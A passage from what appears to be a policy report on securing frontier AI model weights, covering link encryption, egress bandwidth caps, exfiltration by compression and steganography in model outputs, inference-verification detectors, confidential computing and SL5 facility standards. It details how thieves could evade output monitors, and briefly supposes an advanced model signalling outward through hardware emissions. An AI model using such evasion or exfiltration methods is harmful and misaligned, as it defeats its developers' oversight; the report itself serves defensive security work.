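Exchange every 500 steps: 6,200 terabytes × $15 ≈ $93,000

A leading intelligence service could afford either, but many more attackers could afford the second. An interceptor who could tell when the finished weights were being transferred would need about $60 worth of storage to record a single transfer.

Weights also lose value over time. A model from 2026 will probably be badly outdated by the time anyone can decrypt recorded traffic containing it, although the training data and methods might remain sensitive for longer. Quantum-resistant keys are still worth having because they cost little compared with a training run. But for weights, a flaw that an attacker can exploit this year is more urgent.

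### Whether encryption is enough

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. For now, the draft forbids direct network connections between the enclaves that hold weights and requires large transfers between them to travel on encrypted drives. A training run that exchanges full gradients between Wisconsin and Atlanta would break this rule.

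As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests having couriers carry gradients between sites once a day. With 10-second steps, each site's copy of the model would train separately for 8,640 steps between exchanges, 360 times the interval in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments. Daily exchange might work better for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, because much of that work is generating attempts, which requires little coordination between sites.

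There is a good case that the ban on connections is too strict. Cryptographers have studied AES for over 25 years without finding a practical way to break it. A US government program allows agencies to send classified information over untrusted networks with two layers of commercial encryption, and the draft's two-supplier rule comes from that program. MUSCULAR succeeded on unencrypted links, which is a reason to encrypt links rather than ban them.

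Attackers usually get around a cipher instead of breaking it. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments around the world for decades. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls that could let an attacker decrypt private connections. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken commercial encryption products. If a link is encrypted by two devices from different suppliers, an operation with 1,000 specialists and years to prepare might compromise both suppliers, or bribe somebody who manages both devices.

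Data also has to be unencrypted at some point inside each site for the chips to use it. An intruder who controls a server that handles the unencrypted weights can copy them before they reach an encryptor. Banning the link would remove one way of getting the weights out, but the intruder could still reach them.

Two well-managed encryptors are probably enough to make the fiber a worse target for criminals and most state operations than the people and machines at either end. The draft's doubts are more reasonable for the few top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop, because those attackers may have compromised the suppliers before the company bought anything. Public evidence is unlikely to show how often they succeed. Crypto AG's customers included governments with their own intelligence services, and the full story of its ownership did not become public until 2020.

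## How fast model weights can leave a site

An intruder who reaches unencrypted weights inside a site still has to get them out, either over the network or on a drive or server that somebody carries out. The time a network transfer takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. The developer controls that speed, so it can slow down a theft even if it hasn't noticed it.

### The transfer-time calculation

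The basic formula is:

time = size in bits ÷ usable outbound rate

The usable rate is the part of the connection's capacity that the thief can take. The illustrative model's 4 terabytes of weights come to 32 trillion bits, so sending them takes:

At 800 gigabits per second: 40 seconds

At 10 gigabits per second: 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes

At 10 megabits per second: 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

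At the highest rate, the theft would be over before anyone could respond to an alarm, while at the lowest the security team would have more than a month to notice it.

A thief can save time by compressing the weights. Models usually work almost as well with 4 bits per weight as with 16, and a 4-bit copy of the illustrative model is 8 trillion bits. Sending that copy out at 10 megabits per second would take about 9 days.

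Weights can be compressed to fewer than 4 bits each. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on two small models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They divided the weights into blocks, replaced each block with the closest match from a short list, and did the same with the remaining errors. Then they rebuilt each model and trained it briefly.

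A model with 1.5 billion weights was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then repaired with extra training. It scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The extra training used only about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training. Random weights that received the same extra training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

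A second model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100. Defenders should probably plan for roughly one bit per weight. The case for 100-fold compression is weaker because it relies on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested how well the compressed model worked.

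| Outbound rate | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 9 days | 2.7 days |

The thief would have to do the compression on the victim's own machines, which creates another chance of detection.

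### A chokepoint built on purpose

Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small enough to send out over almost any connection, but model weights are unusually large. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the data that leaves a developer's inference servers. A low enough cap would stop an attacker who had completely taken over the servers from getting the weights out, while still letting customers use the model.

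Straits and cable landing stations are dangerous because so much traffic depends on them. An outbound limit uses the same kind of dependence for defense, by forcing all data that leaves the protected network through one rate-limited connection at the network's edge. Incoming data can still arrive at full speed. The limit works only if there is no other exit, so a forgotten maintenance connection could defeat it.

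An intruder who controls a machine can change a software limit on how fast it sends data out, because the limit is a setting. A hardware limit relies on equipment that cannot exceed a certain speed. For example, if the only way out is an old network port that supports no more than 10 megabits per second, someone has to visit the building and replace the port to raise the speed.

The limit restricts the loss even if nobody detects the intruder. In an unnoticed week at 10 megabits per second, a thief could send:

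10 million bits × 604,800 seconds ÷ 8 ≈ 0.76 terabytes

That is 19 percent of the uncompressed weights, and an incomplete model is worth much less than a whole one. But it is also 76 percent of a 4-bit copy and more than twice the size of a 1.15-bit copy. A cautious developer would therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy. To make the 1.15-bit copy take a year, the limit would have to be:

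2.3 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 73,000 bits per second

This is only slightly faster than a 1990s dial-up modem. If ten sites hold the same model, each needs a limit ten times lower, because a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

Changing the weights themselves offers less protection. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this increased the size of a compressed copy by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help investigators after a theft but does not slow the theft.

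### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it can link several buildings, including offices. The weight enclaves are inside it and contain only the machines that need the weights, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers work outside the enclave, sending requests in and receiving results through hardware that limits outbound data.

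The draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. This rule covers training traffic between sites, because that traffic averages 640 times a 10-megabit limit even if the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce outgoing data. A developer can put systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, or remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. The most capable model could send out only the plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. The first two methods require more software inside the enclave, and the developer has to check all of it.

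The draft does not set a numerical limit, so each organization has to calculate its own from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The draft says this method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where they are not, the draft requires other protections.

### The weak point is legitimate output

A site that serves the public has to let its answers out. If it produces a million tokens per second and each takes up 4 bytes, it needs:

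1,000,000 × 4 × 8 = 32 megabits per second

If a thief took over the whole channel, the weights would be gone in:

32 trillion ÷ 32 million = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

A 4-bit copy would take about 3 days. The company cannot set the limit below 32 megabits per second without turning customers away, and it would need a higher limit for busy periods. A million tokens per second is not an extreme assumption. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with 1 terabyte of text per day, about three times as much.

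If a thief used the whole channel, customers would get no answers and would complain long before the 12 days were over. A more careful thief would hide the weights in ordinary-looking messages, a technique called steganography, and send them to accounts that accomplices control. If hidden weights made up a tenth of the outgoing data, sending the full file would take 116 days, and sending a 1.15-bit copy would take about 8 days.

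Internal research needs much less outbound bandwidth. If 1,000 researchers read a model's answers day and night at 300 words per minute, they would need about 6,700 tokens per second, or 213 kilobits per second, assuming four tokens for every three words. At that rate, the full weights would take nearly five years to leave and a 4-bit copy more than a year. AI agents can read much faster than people, but a developer can keep the busiest ones inside the enclave. A bandwidth limit is even more practical for training, because a run at a single site needs to send out little except progress reports until it finishes.

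Pictures, sound and video make the problem much worse for public services. Brown and colleagues modeled the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion weights through 200,000 accounts, with hidden data making up a tenth of the output. The table shows how long the theft would take under their assumptions.

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
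| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These times are close to the worst case because they assume 200,000 accounts, the most that Brown and colleagues thought a thief could use without attracting attention. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, as they also assumed, a thief using text alone would have an 83 percent chance of finishing the theft of the compressed copy but only about a 0.2 percent chance for the full weights.

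A company can reduce the danger by generating images and video on separate machines, so that the language model's servers need to send only text. The separate machines would still need fast connections, so this would not protect the weights of the image and video models.

These numbers help explain why the experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed strongly about limits on outbound data. A limit low enough to stop a thief would barely affect an isolated research group but would severely disrupt a popular chatbot.

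### Checking that answers are genuine

A company that cannot reduce its output can check whether the output contains hidden data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software chooses one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, text and seed, the software should choose the same token again. A separate, trusted server can therefore repeat the calculation and look for differences, which would appear if an intruder had chosen tokens to carry hidden data.

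Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. The server can also check a random sample of answers instead of every one.

Even answers that no one has tampered with do not always match. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model outputs, so a thief can hide data by choosing between them.

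Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For one of the largest, they estimated that the method would reduce the share of the output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. At the site with a million tokens per second, the 12-day theft would take more than six years, though a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight could still leave in about 166 days.

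The estimate assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs, take over the checking server, predict which answers it will check, or send data in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. An intruder who controls the inference servers might be able to do some of these things, so the checking server needs stronger isolation than the servers it checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO (2026)* proposes a way to close some of those other channels. Devices on every wire into and out of a data center would record hashes of the traffic, so an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A gateway would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in the technical labels attached to them. The proposal's main purpose is to let outsiders verify what a data center has been computing, but it would also close these channels to a thief.

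False alarms are another problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a method for judging single tokens but leave open how to combine the results over many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the method labels dangerous. On four models, nearly every stream of 250 genuine answers set off an alarm. The rule also missed every attack by a simulated intruder who did not know the seed.

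Their own method collects weak evidence across many answers. The score starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is the highest plausible rate of such mismatches in genuine answers, and λ determines how much each answer counts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If one in ten answers has a mismatch, as expected, ten answers change the score by a factor of:

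2.8 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38

If an attack raises this to three in ten, the factor is:

2.8³ × 0.8⁷ ≈ 4.6

The score would then pass 200, the alarm level in the tests, after about 35 answers. With genuine traffic, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and the software stay similar to those the company used to measure normal mismatches.

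In the tests, the method caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and genuine traffic never triggered an alarm. Intruders who knew the seed and used only near-ties were harder to catch. The method detected one who sent 0.026 bits per token through one model, but on another model it missed an intruder who sent 0.030 bits per token. At a million tokens per second, the second intruder would send about 30,400 bits per second and need:

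32 trillion ÷ 30,400 ≈ 1.05 billion seconds, or about 33 years

Even a 1.15-bit copy of the weights would take more than two years. Each test covered only 250 answers, so longer monitoring might catch such an intruder too. But the 256-bit key to an encrypted backup would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

### One-way links and RAND's secure inference design

A data diode physically restricts data to one direction. In a typical fiber version, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has only a detector, so no software command can reverse the flow. The receiver cannot report that something is missing, so the sender has to repeat data or add extra information that lets the receiver correct errors.

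Diodes are useful for loading weights into an isolated site. At 10 gigabits per second, the illustrative model would arrive in 53 minutes, and nothing could return by the same link. But an inference site also needs an outgoing path for its answers. A diode on that path stops attackers from using it to get in, but it does not stop them from hiding weights in the answers, so the path still needs a limit on outgoing data or a way to check the output.

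RAND's secure inference design, published in August 2026, should meet SL5. It combines diodes and strict partitions with formally verified protocols for communication between the parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design follows its specification in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody tries. The proof cannot show that the specification is complete or that a supplier built the chip correctly. RAND also wants each component to have only the features it needs, which leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find and makes the proofs easier.

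According to RAND, developers could build such a site with existing technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the complete system is still unproven in practice. The site would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so it would not suit a consumer service that changes its software every few days.

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is the hardest of these, because the service must work during a crisis and the site's restrictions would slow repairs. An emergency service would probably need a second secure site.

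### What developers have deployed

Anthropic has published the most about its limits on outbound bandwidth. In May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 measures to protect its weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

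In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security, so they are better evidence about lost productivity than about how well a finished site would resist an attack.

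Anthropic also built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless error. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the check as a way to detect attackers who secretly modify a model, so its purpose is to protect the model's integrity. It would not necessarily catch a thief who leaves the model unchanged and hides its weights in the choice of tokens. Anthropic seems interested in that problem too, since Keri Warr, who works there, is an author of both studies on detecting hidden weights.

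OpenAI has described its measures in less detail. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks and that its internal systems blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. Blocking by default reduces the number of connections that weights could leave through, but an approved connection can still carry them out if it is fast enough.

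Neither company has published an actual rate limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Both have some reason to keep the figure secret, because a limit close to normal traffic would reveal how much they serve. But a hardware limit works even if the attacker knows the number, and an independent auditor could confirm the limit without publishing it.

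## Physical access to servers and chips

A cap on outbound traffic does not stop somebody from carrying model weights out of the building on a drive. A portable drive that holds 4 terabytes of weights fits in a pocket. A person with physical access to the machines may also be able to steal encryption keys, alter equipment or shut the site down.

### Intruders

An outsider has to get past a fence, a building entrance and usually a locked door to the server hall. Inside, the easiest thing to steal is a storage drive. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without its key, so the intruder needs either the key or time at a machine that is already using the weights.

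Alarms and guards limit that time. If an intruder could copy unencrypted weights to a portable drive at 1 gigabyte per second, and guards arrived after five minutes, the loss would be:

1 gigabyte × 300 seconds = 300 gigabytes, or 7.5 percent of the illustrative model's weights

A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight would just fit, but someone would first have to make it on the site's own computers. Breaking equipment takes much less time, so an outsider without an employee's help is probably a bigger threat to the machines than to the weights.

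### Insiders and contractors

Employees, cleaners and repair technicians are allowed inside the site and, depending on their jobs, could reach weights, keys or equipment. *AI Security Priorities* cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States, and a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Badge readers record which card was used but not who used it. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at a Google building while the engineer was in China.

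Companies can give fewer people access, investigate those who have it and forbid anyone to work alone. Some invented numbers show what the last rule achieves. Suppose 50 people may enter a server hall, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent

If 50 people have access to the servers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of agreeing to help an attacker, the chance that at least one agrees is about 39 percent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 percent. A two-person rule therefore reduces the risk from 39 to 9 percent if two such people can arrange to work together. Assigning pairs at random reduces it further, because 50 people can form 1,225 pairs and any particular two will seldom share a shift. The benefit is smaller if one recruit can bring in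 another, since the chances are then no longer independent.

The same rule can apply to commands. Software can split a key so that two people, wherever they are, have to approve any copying of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because they act on their own inside the site's systems. Requiring human approval can restrict these agents even though doors and background checks don't affect them.

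### Tampered equipment

Someone who alters a server or chip before delivery doesn't have to enter the site. A hidden change could leak keys or weights, or make the equipment fail on command.

The best-known allegation of hardware tampering is a 2018 report that Chinese agents had added spy chips to Supermicro server boards. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists this as a supply chain attack, but the companies involved denied it and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Better evidence of tampering comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and modifying it.

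The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires buyers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Buyers also have to test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. A sample would probably reveal a fault in a whole batch but miss a single altered server. Chipmakers have to prevent tampering during design and manufacture, because a change made then could bypass every other protection. Buyers may find this hard to enforce because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little leverage.

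### Power, cooling and management controls

Computers control a data center's pumps, chillers and switchgear. An attacker who takes over these computers could stop the chips or damage equipment, but would not normally get any model weights. In the earlier example, cooling water warmed by 20°C in about two minutes after the chillers stopped, so staff would have little time to intervene. Operators can isolate these computers from other networks and install mechanical or electrical cutoffs that work even if the software sends the wrong command.

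Equipment suppliers often want a remote connection so that they can diagnose faults quickly. The connection helps keep the site running but gives an attacker another way in. Lee describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers, in which the hackers reached account and banking data. The case shows that criminals attack such suppliers, but it is less clear from it whether they could have controlled a customer's equipment.

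Most servers contain a small management computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system has failed. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code on this computer can survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software. An attacker could use it to access weights or carry out sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving the management network the strictest protection on the site, because one compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. Any limit on outbound data has to cover this network too.

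### Electromagnetic leakage

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use varies slightly with the work it is doing. An attacker who measures either may be able to infer some of the data being processed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, interviewed and consulted 21 security experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. According to the report, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these measurements. Outside researchers find this hard to check because chipmakers keep their designs secret.

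Keys are at much greater risk than weights. Suppose an attacker could learn one bit per second in this way:

256-bit key: 256 seconds, or just over 4 minutes

Illustrative model's weights: 32 trillion seconds, or about 1 million years

The usual defense against spying on hardware emissions is a set of measures that the US government calls TEMPEST, including metal-shielded rooms and equipment that smooths the power supply. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. That is speculative, but the same shielding would reduce both risks.

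### Encrypted computing on AI chips

Chips cannot run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the site has to decrypt the weights first. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that is closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and to the machine's administrators.

The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine must pass a check called attestation before it receives the decryption key. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. A separate server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If both are correct, the server releases the decryption key, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights.

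Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. It also doesn't normally show where the chip is or whether somebody has attached another device to the machine.

In a typical Nvidia system, a protected virtual machine on the CPU holds all the sensitive code and data before passing them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculations, and it can also configure the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPUs' protection therefore depends on the assumptions behind the CPU's protection. The draft SL5 standard requires a stricter arrangement, in which the AI chip controls its own memory and is the only place where weights are decrypted. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC already leaves the CPU out of the trusted area.

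A large model also has to cross the connections between chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections into one protected area. Divided among those GPUs, the illustrative model's weights would take up:

4,000 gigabytes ÷ 72 ≈ 56 gigabytes per GPU

That is less than the memory of a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, so one rack could run the whole model without sending weights outside the protected area. A large training run would still need encrypted links between racks. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that the racks would be available from the second half of the year. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98 percent of the performance of an unprotected system. If customers get that, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose the equivalent of 2,000 chips to confidential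 computing, a small loss for protecting a frontier model.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

In 2025, several research teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secrets from memory protected by Intel's or AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to SecurityWeek, one of the attacks, TEE.fail, worked on the latest versions of these TEEs and also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

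AMD and Intel had never promised to stop physical attacks, so neither treated this as a broken promise. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and it gave the same answer to a second physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also left its position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory, and that the software countermeasures the researchers recommended were likely to be expensive.

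AMD did release updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as extra protection for a problem outside the company's guarantee. That flaw was in firmware, which a company can update on machines it has already sold. TEE.fail exploits how the CPU encrypts memory, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) explains that fixing this requires new hardware.

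The technical obstacle is the size of modern memory. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption every time it wrote data, but it had to keep track of those changes. Its first version could protect only about 128 megabytes, and the illustrative model's weights are about 31,000 times larger. Intel and AMD gave up some protection so that their server chips could encrypt far more memory at high speed.

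The other reason for the exclusion is that cloud companies guard their buildings. A bank that rents a server mainly worries about hackers, other customers and remote administrators, and a TEE helps against all of them. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about people with physical access to the servers. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, for example, runs models for Anthropic, so Anthropic depends partly on technicians it did not hire. Confidential computing can prevent software run by those technicians from reading the weights, but it offers much less assurance against physical attacks on the hardware.

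*TEE Anchor* proposes that the organization operating a machine should also vouch for it. A customer could then refuse to send secrets to a genuine chip in an unknown location. This should help against an attacker who studies a server in a private laboratory, but not against a technician at the organization's own site.

### Modules that hold the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a device whose security guarantee would cover physical attacks. It would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would accept prompts and return answers, but would have no command for exporting the weights. If sensors detected someone opening the case, the module could erase its contents.

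Banks already use a simpler version, the hardware security module, to protect encryption keys. A weight module is much harder to build because it needs the computing power of a full AI chip, and a frontier model needs dozens of chips. One proposed design stores the weights in a memory that can be written only once and uses a separate memory for questions and answers. Fixed circuits would keep the weights from leaking into the second memory. Like RAND's secure inference design, the device would leave out everything it doesn't need, including an operating system and general-purpose software.

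Such a module would suit inference better than training, because training constantly changes the weights. It also wouldn't stop someone from training a weaker model on the protected model's answers. The proposal aims to keep the loss of speed below 10 percent. Leading companies estimate that tamper protection strong enough to withstand attacks by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete device is probably several years from production.

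Automatic erasure would make disruption easier. An earthquake or a faulty sensor might erase the weights, and a saboteur could try to set off the alarm. An operator would need a protected copy elsewhere and enough spare modules to load it onto.

### The draft SL5 standard as a building specification

Much of the draft SL5 standard describes a building, with rules adapted from the US government's requirements for SCIFs, the secure rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Any computer with a network path to protected information must be inside a Red Zone, the standard's main restricted area.

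| Part of the site | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding; no windows unless safety rules require them |
| Entrances and exits | Two interlocking doors, multifactor login and sensors that detect a second person slipping through |
| People | At least two authorized people present at all times; a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance |
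| Devices | No wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing |
| Racks that process protected models | Shielding of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz |
| Alarms | A response within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers |

A hall full of running servers presumably counts as accessible material, so the five-minute limit would apply, and guards based at a police station half an hour away could not meet it.

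The shielding requirement is very demanding. Every 10 decibels reduces a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels leaves:

1 ÷ 10¹⁰, or one ten-billionth

Every gap for a cable or cooling pipe could leak some of the signal. A run on 100,000 chips, with 72 in each rack, would need almost 1,400 shielded racks. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary, and a lower figure could make the racks much easier to build.

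These requirements must be in the plans before construction starts. An operator can install new software in a finished data center, but putting continuous shielding around a hall already full of pipes, cables and running machines would be slow and expensive. Chips take even longer to change, because their security features have to be in the design before the maker sends it to the factory. IAPS also concludes that building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. For this reason, the first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding they need it.

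That may be too optimistic. *AI Security Priorities*, also from 2026, estimates that a developer could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years, until 2031 or later, and need government support. The draft is meant above all for companies close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both the five-year estimate and OpenAI's forecast are right, OpenAI will have automated researchers years before it has SL5 facilities to protect them.

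### Official standards and their gaps

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers but did not set any.

NIST took a first step a year later with Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239. It covers the computing environment, which includes the systems that store data, run models, manage the machines and give users access. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. The draft discusses insiders and tampered hardware as threats, but its advice doesn't cover who should be allowed into the building. The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

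In a February 2026 analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a frontier training site. It found that the standards don't fill the gap because they weren't designed for such sites. Outside classified settings, they rarely recommend adequate controls on electromagnetic leakage. Standard monitoring tools also may not keep up with the traffic between AI chips. The foundation recommends adding AI requirements to the existing rules rather than starting again.

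The draft SL5 standard follows that approach. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalog of security measures and covers much of what SP 800-239 leaves out, including walls, doors and personnel. However, it comes from a nonprofit task force, and no company has to follow it. The foundation's analysis also assumes that one company owns and uses the whole site. Many frontier developers rent their sites, so a practical standard would have to specify whether the developer or the landlord hires the guards and approves the technicians.

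### What developers disclose

Developers reveal little about how secure their sites are. Outside assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes those assessments, but it has said that sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of its current safeguards.

The companies have been more open about what they think future models will need. According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, Anthropic has co-published a paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for the highest-risk models. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the draft SL5 standard as individuals. None of this shows how much of today's hardware has these protections.

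Past incidents suggest that outsiders may not hear about every security failure. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. A company still investigating an intrusion may not be able to judge that reliably.

### Objections on cost, speed and vetting

The two-person rule would probably cost less than it seems. Meta expects a run on 100,000 chips to suffer a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If a quarter of these needed two people in the server hall for an hour, the work would take:

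80 × 1/4 × 2 = 40 hours of labor per day, or five eight-hour shifts

A company that can buy 100,000 chips can also afford five more technicians per day, but finding enough people who can pass the background checks would be harder.

Researchers would face more disruption than technicians. Under the draft, every terminal connected to the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, even in an office in San Francisco. Researchers could not work on that network from home, bring in a phone or join a video call at their desks. Taken literally, the draft would also require each of them to have the clearance meant for people who look after the weights, or an escort all day. The rule makes sense for a server hall but seems far too strict for an office, where a terminal has no direct access to the weights. AI companies are competing to release models and hire researchers, so if only one company adopted these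 rules, it could fall behind.

Companies also have little financial reason to go this far. A developer pays for the walls and loses time, while much of the benefit goes to national security. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest for this reason, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests public funding, government contracts or rules that apply to every developer. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from stricter standards. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Their commercial interest is still a reason to treat the recommendations about audits more cautiously, though the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

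Private vetting may be the hardest problem. Under the draft, employees would fill out a form modeled on the government's security clearance questionnaire. Those in the most sensitive jobs would also have interviews and a new check every 13 months. But a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and someone who lies to an employer usually risks less than someone who lies to federal investigators. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict monitoring, and checks on foreign employees are harder to standardize. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that government help may be necessary. Short of a full clearance process, the government could check only for ties to foreign intelligence.

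Government vetting has limits too. Ronald Pelton and Edward Snowden both held security clearances and revealed some of the NSA's most closely guarded programs. Even the best background check cannot reliably predict what a person will do years later, so the two-person rule and the limits on outbound data would still need to apply to people who pass.

The draft would also let a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its buildings, even though the company may be in a hurry to open them. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question. An outside inspector could at least check the doors, shielding and guards' response time without seeing the weights.

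## One site or many: hardening, dispersal and deterrence

Spreading a model over several sites makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal. The right number of sites depends on which danger is greater and on whether one event could hit them all.

### Five sites instead of one

Suppose a war has a 10 percent chance of destroying any given compute site. A company with a single campus then has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If it divides the same capacity equally among five sites, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all five is:

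0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001 percent

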